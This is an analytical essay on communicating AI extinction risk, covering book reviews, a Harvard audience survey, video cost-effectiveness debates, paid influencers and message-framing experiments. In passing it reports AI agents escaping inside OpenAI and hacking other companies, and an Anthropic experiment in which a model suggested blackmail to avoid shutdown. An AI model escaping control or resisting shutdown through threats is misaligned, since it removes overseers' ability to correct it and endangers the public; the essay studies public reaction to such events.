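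The most useful criticism came from people who think the danger is real. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, and his main complaint is about how Sable, the AI in the book's story, becomes dangerous. A new "parallel scaling technique" makes it far more intelligent when it runs on a huge number of chips at once. Most researchers who worry about AI expect several competing systems to improve over years, with some time to catch them misbehaving, while MIRI expects one system to turn dangerous almost at once. Alexander thinks the invented technique just assumes MIRI is right. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares believe something like it is likely, they should have defended that belief at length. He still recommends the book to ordinary readers.

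Collier makes the same point more forcefully and reaches the opposite verdict. She found only two sentences in the introduction about *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument doesn't depend on such a leap. Collier doesn't believe him, with good reason, because the book's pessimism rests heavily on the claim that humanity gets one try at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, engineers get many tries, since they can learn from each system before they build the next. She therefore refuses to praise the book merely for making people care about AI risk. Its authors want to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and she thinks that proposal makes sense only if their particular story about AI is true.

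Which of them is right depends on what one wants readers to do. Readers can conclude that AI might be very dangerous, and that governments should look into it, without following the dispute over takeoff. But the authors ask readers to support a worldwide halt, and those readers deserve to know that the case for it depends on a disputed premise. A less prominent reader who had hoped for a clear account of why experts are worried wrote in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book did not supply one, so the complaint isn't confined to specialists defending their own research.

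Kraus made a different objection to Sable in December 2025. He called it unrealistic that the developers in the story do no real safety testing, that governments have no meaningful rules, and that nobody suspects an AI even when it launches cyberattacks and starts a plague. Events the following summer tested these assumptions a little. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These agents were more like Sable than a sceptic might have guessed, and Linß, reviewing the German edition that September, found it oppressive how much of the story resembled reality. But people noticed what was happening, unlike those in the book. OpenAI admitted at least part of it at the end of July, and more came out in August.

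### An audience at Harvard

Reviews show what a few professional readers thought, but Soares has also tried to measure what ordinary listeners take from the argument. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, he gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on the book, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. He then took audience questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares gave them the same anonymous survey before and after, matched the answers of 89 people who completed both, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

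The main question, adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, was how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is if companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability bands. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each band and so report a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median can only move by whole bands. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

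Newcomers moved most:

| How much they already knew | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) An author of a popular book would hope for this pattern, in which the book has the largest effect on its intended readers. The fall among experts is two people out of ten, which could easily be chance.

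The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. People's average confidence in their estimates of the risk also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

The audience chose to spend a Wednesday evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so these figures shouldn't be read as a forecast of how the book will affect the public. Attendees arrived with a median estimate of 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. On the global priority question, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Students who thought the idea was silly presumably stayed away, and nobody knows how an hour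 with Soares would have affected their views.

The survey also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice but heard a different talk in between, or none. Without one, some of the six-point rise could have come from sitting among worried people, or from politeness towards a speaker who was also helping to run the survey, rather than from the argument itself. Half the audience is also missing from the matched results. Anyone who was unimpressed and skipped the second survey is left out of both averages, so the 89 people included may not be typical even of those in the room. Kestin and Soares admit to the self-selection, the missing answers and the social pressure. Their statistical tests make it unlikely that the rise among these 89 people was random noise, but don't show what caused it. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask again a month later, when some of the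 effect may have worn off.

### Sales, coverage and influence

The book lost money, as its authors had expected. MIRI (2025), in its appeal to donors that December, wrote that the costs of producing and promoting it had "far exceeded any income". MIRI wanted attention and was pleased with what it got, though it had put other work aside to get it. It described "a pretty significant splash", with polarised reactions from journalists, but added that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. MIRI (2025), in a job advertisement the same month, wrote of doors that had "cracked open". Its communications team grew from 5 people to 13 by March. But the appeal raised just over $1.8 million towards a target of $6 million, well short even with the $1.6 million matching grant added.

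A sale shows that somebody paid for a copy, which they may not have read. Coverage shows that an editor expected an audience to be interested, and Marche's review counts as coverage as much as the Guardian's does. Neither can show that a reader changed their mind, let alone that a government changed course.

Politicians' own words and actions are better evidence. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026. The next month, in an announcement that refers to the book, he said he was pushing legislation on keeping AI controllable. Other members of Congress told MIRI that the book had been valuable to their thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares also joined other researchers to brief Bernie Sanders, who later proposed his ban on superintelligence. But people tend to be kind to authors about their books, and a politician who is already worried about AI may pick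 up a bestseller because it is a useful prop. Nobody knows what Sherman and Sanders would have done without the book.

Impressions of the public mood are even less reliable. MIRI's staff reported in December 2025 that friends and strangers were much more aware of the issue than before. In 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast episode with Soares as the guest, started from the premise that everyone had moved on. Both sides were probably describing the people they happened to talk to.

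By autumn 2026 MIRI said that the global conversation on AI had begun. It linked this to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, to calls for a slowdown from company heads and employees, and to AI systems going rogue. The book may have prepared some journalists and officials to take these events seriously. But AI agents were breaking into companies that summer, which would have alarmed people even without the book. To separate the two effects, MIRI would have needed to track people's beliefs from before the launch and compare those who came across the book with similar people who did not. In its December 2025 appeal, three months after publication, MIRI wrote that it needed to hire someone to measure which of its messages were working.

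## Podcasts, video and television: how many people, for how long

Interviews for the 2025 book drew millions of views, but a view can mean that someone watched a three-hour podcast or only three seconds of a clip. Comparing channels also requires knowing how long people stay and how much of the argument they could repeat afterwards. YouTube makes view counts public and lets creators see watch time, but hardly anybody tests what viewers understood.

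### From prime time to TikTok

A big television interview reaches millions of people in one evening. Donald Trump's appearance on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2026 drew 7.8 million viewers, a low figure for him, according to *Trump’s ‘60 Minutes’ Interview Draws 2nd-Smallest Audience Since 2015* (Katz and Bastidas, 2026). An AI researcher would probably draw fewer. A guest with a few minutes can state the danger and perhaps give one reason for it. Viewers mostly learn that an expert is frightened, because there is rarely time to explain why a machine without malice would kill anyone.

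A podcast guest may talk for two or three hours, which is enough time to explain every step of the argument and answer several objections. But the audience is usually smaller, and most of it leaves early. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short videos about AI safety, counted about 1 million YouTube views for all episodes of the Future of Life Institute's podcast combined. He gave the figure in the comments on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (2025), which tries to estimate what such videos achieve for the money. Viewers of his own most popular podcasts watch an average of 12% of an episode. At that rate, the average viewer would watch about 22 minutes of a three-hour interview. YouTube's figures leave out people who listen on audio apps, who may be more attentive.

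Explainer videos can reach a much larger audience, though for less time per view. In 2025, AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, released a cinematic video about AI 2027, an imagined history of the next few years of AI. By late December it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, or about nine and a half minutes per view. A story keeps people watching, but viewers may remember the plot and forget the reasons for believing it. One critic complained that the video made no argument.

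The documentary *The AI Doc* is longer than the AI 2027 video, but fewer people saw it in cinemas. In it, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, questions leading figures in AI about its dangers and promise. The film opened in 786 American cinemas in March 2026 and took $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At $12 a ticket, that would be about 106,000 people. If they all stayed for the full 104 minutes, they watched for roughly 180,000 hours, about an eighth of the total for the AI 2027 video. These figures exclude home viewing, which began in April. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, which is more than fifty for every cinema ticket in the estimate above.

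Short clips reach people who would never choose a documentary about AI, but most of them swipe away before the end. One of Trazzi's TikTok clips, featuring former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had 1.4 million views. About 15.5% of viewers watched to the end, and about 11,000 people, fewer than one in a hundred, followed Trazzi's account. A two- or three-minute clip can convey one point accurately, but it is of little use to viewers who lack the background to see why the point matters.

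None of these comes close to Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, which had 173 million views by 25 September 2026 (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). A campaign can commission a video, but it can't plan for a thread like that.

### The price of a minute

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) proposed a common unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, to help donors decide which videos to fund. They modelled their comparison on GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Chen has a stake in the answer, which he disclosed in the version he published for Manifund, a funding organisation that had already backed AI safety videos and was considering backing more.

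Their formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The three Qs are weights:

- **Qa is the quality of the audience.** A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1. Someone with more influence, or a student who might become a researcher, counts for more.
- **Qf is the fidelity of the message.** The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. If an evaluator would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video gets a quarter.
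- **Qm is the alignment of the message with the evaluator's own values.** It runs from 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants people to hear, to −1, for the exact opposite.

Dividing the total by the cost gives a figure per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen counted the value of unpaid work as a cost and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

For Miles, they estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes by assuming that people watched 33% of each video. They put his costs at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment. They multiplied this by a weight of 12, based entirely on his audience, to get about 379. Abramovitch had asked around 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of him.

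By this method, good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch compared this with paying people the average world wage to watch videos, which would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and with YouTube advertisements, which would buy about 8. The comparison favors the channels because only their figures include the weights. Without the weights, Miles's channel produces about three times as many minutes per dollar as paying people to watch, which is still good but much less impressive.

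### How a weight changes the winner

The estimate for Trazzi's TikTok clips depends heavily on judgement. People watched them for 4.15 million minutes between June and September 2025. Abramovitch valued Trazzi's time at $2,000 a week for 13 weeks, or $26,000, which gives 160 minutes per dollar, five times Miles's raw figure. But he gave the clips a weight of only 0.1 because he thought TikTok's audience was low quality and excerpts from other people's podcasts conveyed their message poorly.

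Trazzi proposed a weight of about 1. He pointed out that 61% of his viewers were over 35, that more than half lived in rich countries, and that most of the viewing time came from his longer clips. He had at first set the fidelity of his clips at 0.9, then halved it after another commenter doubted that anyone scrolling through TikTok engages properly. He also thought Miles's audience weight was too high compared with the 4 that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. Giving Miles a 4 as well, and accepting Trazzi's weight for his own clips, reverses the order:

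| | Raw minutes per dollar | Original weight | Adjusted minutes | Alternative weight | Adjusted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles's videos | 31.6 | 12 | 379 | 4 | 126 |
| Trazzi's clips | 160 | 0.1 | 16 | 1 | 160 |

Miles goes from being 24 times as cost-effective as the clips to being less cost-effective than they are, although the viewing time for each has not changed. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, ignored the weights and the minutes watched and ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, AI in Context came second with 36, and Miles had 7.

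Some of the data behind the estimates was also wrong or disputed. Abramovitch and Chen at first underestimated Trazzi's TikTok viewing time by a factor of about ten. Miles replied that his channel alone had over 46 million minutes of watch time, and that his videos for Computerphile, a popular computing channel, added an estimated 97 million. He had received only about $300,000 in grants. He calculated that the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the estimate's $1 million cost figure was supposed to include the years when Miles funded himself, which is a fair point about the cost but doesn't address the missing watch time.

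The formula also treats an hour of one person's attention as equal to a minute each from sixty people. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour in depth. Abramovitch said he would choose the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, defended long videos by saying that, in his experience, a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers than a view of a long video, because short-form creators have little power to make viewers do anything. This is useful evidence about selling products, and probably about recruiting volunteers, but it is weaker evidence about whether a clip can make a voter aware of an issue.

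Abramovitch invited readers to enter their own weights and did not want his figures to cause large shifts in funding. That seems the right way to use them. The calculation can help identify a very expensive project or a creator whom donors have overlooked, but it can't determine whether reaching one student in San Francisco is worth more than reaching a dozen strangers on TikTok.

### Who pays, and who admits it

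Most AI safety videos depend on donors, though a few channels cover much of their cost through advertising and sponsors. Rational Animations told Abramovitch that it had received about $4.4 million in grants, and he found that it had spent more than all the other channels in his comparison combined. Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, had given it at least $2.8 million. The Future of Life Institute started a media programme in 2025, planning to spend $100,000 a month, and has funded 30 projects through it. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, from the San Francisco venue Mox, offered twenty people three months of paid, full-time work and justified the expense with a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Chen had earlier suggested such a fellowship at Mox as something Manifund might do.

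Campaigners also pay established creators, since building an audience from nothing is slow. ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Payment influenced what went out, so these videos don't count as earned media. Some videos backed by safety groups discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave without mentioning the risk of extinction.

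On 5 September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube following, published a video about an offer she had refused. According to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026), a lobbying firm offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity, but would not tell her who was funding it. The firm had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show. Hossenfelder said that people also pay for optimistic videos, and that creators disclose very few of these deals. Without the funder's name, nobody can tell whether a known safety group was behind the offer or how many others accepted it.

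There is more evidence of secrecy on the industry's side. WIRED found that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fund backed by technology investors and executives, was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, often without clear labels. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarised the findings, and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, condemned the posts as deceptive in *ICYMI* (2026). 虎嗅网 reported that the going rate was $5,000 a clip. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no sign of payment. Model Republic belongs to a watchdog that is critical of AI companies,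 and it inferred many of the payments.

AI companies also spend more on promotion than most charities could afford. In *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, Plunkett (2026) mocked them for offering creators up to $600,000.

Paying a creator is not dishonest in itself, and a sponsor's money doesn't make a warning false. But people trust a favourite YouTuber partly because they think the opinions are the YouTuber's own, and a hidden payment from either side exploits that trust. Advocates who ask the public to believe something alarming have the most to lose if a payment comes out later, so they should label everything they fund, including work funded by grants that leave the creator free to choose the script.

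### What a view is worth

A view count measures how often a video was played, not whether viewers believed it. Trazzi prefers to count what viewers do afterwards. His best example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that was entirely about emailing politicians. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, while a collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations drew far more views but fewer emails. Actions can be a weak measure too, since at the rate ControlAI saw in Britain, 2,000 emails would win one or two politicians' signatures.

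Others have tried to measure belief directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people who had seen its articles or videos. On average, 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. It multiplied such rates by estimated readership and calculated that it had persuaded 1.8 million people. Its founder concedes that the readership figures, mostly based on circulation, may be too high. Another problem is that people taking a survey read the article they are given, while newspaper subscribers may skip it. Wilson gave 100 Americans about three minutes of reading on AI risk, after which 79% reported being more concerned. He had no comparison group, asked people outright whether the text had changed their minds, and drew a fifth of his sample from friends and family. His result makes it plausible that brief exposure can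 change people's views, but we can't tell from it by how much or for how long.

Another weakness of long interviews is that they attract people who already care. One of Abramovitch's critics would trade 500,000 half-hour views of *The Cognitive Revolution*, a technical AI podcast, for 20 million views of a 25-second clip, even though the clip's total viewing time would be only about half as long. He suspected that most of the podcast's audience was already doing something about AI or just enjoyed the show.

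Whether this matters depends on what the advocate wants. A small, technical audience is good for recruiting researchers, and Abramovitch noted that trading firms pay heavily to advertise on mathematics channels for the same reason. An advocate who wants voters to demand a law needs to reach other people. Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator who took part in a fellowship for AI communicators in Berkeley, has an audience that is about 70% women, with many viewers from the African diaspora. They might never otherwise hear from the AI safety community, but she mostly talks to them about AI and work rather than the case for a treaty.

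Hosts and recommendation algorithms are also likely to favor drama. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% makes a duller guest than one who expects everybody to die, so audiences may hear the second view more often than its support among researchers justifies. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, told the Berkeley fellows that strangers in bars start listening when he says, "I think we might all die." He warned that technical terms would mean nothing to such listeners.

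Hank Green, whose SciShow took sponsorship from ControlAI, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with one of its authors on his own channel, where he also interviewed critics of AI hype. He leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. In a long conversation, a sceptical host like Green has time to press a guest on the weak steps in an argument, which a television presenter with four minutes does not.

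Advocates can also reply that a careful video can't inform people who don't watch it. Spartz made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and few people watched it at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Those who watched to the end presumably learned what the experiment involved, but if what Spartz told Abramovitch about his viewers holds for this video, the average viewer saw about a third of it.

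## Experiments on which messages change minds

To find out whether a message that draws viewers also changes minds, researchers usually assign different messages to similar people at random and then ask everyone the same questions.

Many of these experiments test *framing*, the choice of which aspect of an issue a message puts first. One speaker might introduce AI as a threat to jobs, and another as a possible cause of extinction. Other experiments test *fear appeals*, messages that try to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. A speaker has to choose both the subject and the tone, because a message about jobs can be frightening and one about extinction can be fairly hopeful.

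### What fear needs in order to work

Health campaigners have long argued about whether frightening people helps. The standard theory is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte (1992) proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* to explain why fear appeals sometimes fail. In this model, listeners first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If they take it seriously, they then judge whether the remedy would work and whether they could carry it out.

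A listener who thinks the remedy is good enough tries to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. Otherwise, the listener tries to control the fear, and may avoid the subject or decide that the speaker is exaggerating. A more frightening message can therefore make people less likely to act. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Researchers still disagree about the effect of fear itself, but according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that it helps to tell people how to cope with a threat.

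The theory is harder to apply to AI than to smoking, because people can't avoid the risk from superintelligence by changing their own habits. The remedy is political, so a listener has to believe both that a law or treaty would work and that their own vote or email would help bring it about. Advocates often spend most of their time on the threat, and many are not very hopeful about the remedy.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

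The most direct test of tone comes from a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna Roniger, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, divided 1,200 Americans at random into a control group and three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either because somebody misused it or because it got out of control. The fearful one covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The winner depended on the question:

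| Question | Article with the largest effect | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk? | Fearful, then mixed, then hopeful | Readers felt afraid, though they found this article less credible |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | Hopeful, but the three articles did not differ significantly | Readers thought regulation would work and found the article credible |
| Should there be a six-month pause? | Fearful | Fear raised support and hope lowered it |
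| Will you read or talk about the risks? | Fearful and hopeful, both with small effects | Either emotion increased interest |

The fearful article cut the share of people who rated existential risk "extremely low" on a seven-point scale to a third of that in the control group. The share who rated it "extremely high" rose from 2% to 9%. Although that is a large relative increase, more than 90% of people who read the deliberately frightening article chose a lower answer.

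Witte's theory fits these results only partly. The hopeful article's results on regulation suggest that people need to believe in the remedy. But the fearful article did not backfire, even though it offered no remedy, and people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The survey may have supplied a remedy by asking about a pause and about an agency like the one that approves medicines. People who read a frightening article in a newspaper aren't given a list of policies, so they may respond differently.

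Roniger could randomise which article people read but not how it made them feel, so her explanations for the effects are less secure than the effects themselves. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory noted that Roniger used only one article per tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. She admits that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and in a later comment she found it hard to give solid recommendations from this study alone. She also noted that Republicans already saw more risk than others but were less supportive of regulation, so frightening them further may not help a campaign for regulation. Her funding came from Lightspeed Grants, a programme with roots in the AI safety community.

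### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared topics rather than tones. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages each. Each person picked the messages in each set that were most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas people rating each message out of ten could give them all the same high score.

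Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. All three messages about children had similar scores, so the theme seems to work regardless of wording. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of the six.

This is a warning to anyone planning to open with extinction, but Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such messages fail to mobilise people. The study had no control group, so its ranking shows only how the messages compare with one another. It cannot show whether the extinction messages had no effect or just a smaller one, or whether the jobs messages had any effect. The researchers also asked respondents to predict their own behaviour rather than giving them a petition to sign.

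Each theme was represented by only three messages, so one message could shift its average considerably. Mental health scored lower because of a message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real. Without that message, people chose the theme as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, though probably not well enough to overtake jobs. The researchers' own focus groups raised doubts about the jobs theme too. Participants cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

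Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these tendencies with AI. Their results fit the explanation about unfamiliar dangers better than the one about avoiding death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also grim, did better than messages about extinction.

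An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used a control group to measure the effect of reading about more ordinary harms. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, some read a similar one on its risks, and the control group saw only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered subjects such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks made people's expectations of AI's effects on these areas 0.80 points more negative, while the article on benefits made them 0.40 points more positive.

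Support for federal regulation moved much less. It rose by 0.21 points among people who read about the risks, and reading about the benefits did not reduce it. The article on risks also lowered people's confidence that science solves more problems than it creates, by 0.22 points, which is a drawback for advocates whose authority comes from being scientists. These figures may be slightly too high or too low, because the researchers removed people who spent under 30 seconds on an article and could not apply the same test to the control group, which had no article to read.

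Length probably matters too. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested a single sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". It changed few opinions. Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not.

### Arguments with and without objections

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, tested arguments rather than tone or theme. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the group's four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated the chance again.

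The arguments came from AI Impacts' list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build highly capable AI systems with their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and so lose control of the future. The list also includes counterarguments, such as that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

When participants saw the counterarguments as well, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Some of those who lowered theirs had called the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%.

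Even that small rise may not mean much. AI Impacts included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, and people found it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is a rough guide at best. People also gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from a set of buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number.

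The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates use it often. A commenter suggested that it may have reassured some participants, because it cited experts who put the chance of extinction at 5%, while half the participants had started at 11% or more. Wilson's pilot study, which found that concern rose after three minutes of reading, also compared an argument from expert opinion with three other texts. A story about gradually losing control had the largest average effect, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

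The Harvard event suggests that speakers don't need to avoid mentioning objections, though the AI Impacts polls could be read as a reason to. Kestin raised counterarguments during the discussion, and the audience's average estimate still went up. Soares was there to answer him, whereas participants in the polls saw objections with no reply. The Harvard audience was also much more worried to begin with, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Another commenter proposed following each counterargument with a response, which would be a good next experiment.

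### When the danger has already happened

The research firm Engagious ran the most recent tests in July and August 2026, while the news was changing. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results of these focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which parts of a script they like.

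In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering to them.

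This supports the idea that people need something concrete before they take an abstract danger seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues had made a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. They thought it could move viewers because Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were part of living memory. The people who wrote messages in 2025 had no real escape to point to, but by August 2026 an advocate did.

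The improvement may have had other causes. The August script also acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less skeptical. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their scores, so its "sizable persuasive effect" can't be compared with the effects in the other experiments.

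The successful script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to the escape, to catastrophe, and finally to specific rules, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives disliked more regulation in general but grudgingly accepted these measures. In the July groups, people supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants only mandatory testing may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everyone.

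### Why the results seem to conflict

Messages that appealed to fear raised readers' estimates of AI risk the most in Roniger's experiment, while messages about extinction came last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Both results can be true because Roniger asked how dangerous people thought AI was, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act. Someone can believe that AI may end the world and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children's chatbot than one about extinction.

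The best evidence that people's beliefs and actions can differ comes from an experiment on other political causes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults for two studies. AI models talked to participants for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

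The approaches that changed attitudes most differed from those that got the most signatures. In the second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the methods. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

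An advocate might therefore explain the argument to strangers and ask only people who already agree to take action. But the eight methods had fairly similar results on signatures, which makes any link between signatures and attitudes hard to detect. Participants were also paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes much less effort than campaigning for a treaty.

The experiments on AI risk also differ in what they compared. Roniger compared each article with no article, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another. Most participants saw one short message and answered questions straight afterwards. In real life they would hear replies from AI companies, talk to friends and forget most of what they had read, so a message that does slightly better than another in a survey might easily do worse after a month.

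Several of the researchers also hoped for a particular answer. Wilson wants a mass movement for AI safety. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, wants to mobilise the public. The Centre for Future Generations co-wrote the paper, and its summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, claims that starting with everyday harms "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The message test could not have shown this, because it did not examine regulation. People with a favourite strategy may be quicker to accept evidence for it, though this is no reason to suspect that anyone invented results.

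### Choosing a message honestly

A speaker who mainly wants to convince people that the risk is serious can reasonably lead with extinction. The message will probably work better with a real incident and a specific remedy than with a list of worried famous people. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The institute based its advice on interviews, group discussions and, according to its *Methods Supplement* (2026), surveys of 8,255 American adults. Its aims include reducing bias in AI and empowering marginalised communities, so its advice may not fully apply to messages about extinction.

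Leading with present harms makes more sense for a speaker who wants laws that would help with several dangers at once. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots. Someone who wants a worldwide halt would then have won a campaign without getting much closer to what they wanted. (Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms is a separate question, which three experiments with 10,800 people, reported by Neuroscience News, addressed.)

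Moving from present harms to extinction is the most promising order for a mixed audience, though it has the least evidence to support it. Roniger's mixed article moved from fear to hope, so it didn't test this order. Engagious tried the whole sequence but didn't compare it with the same material in a different order.

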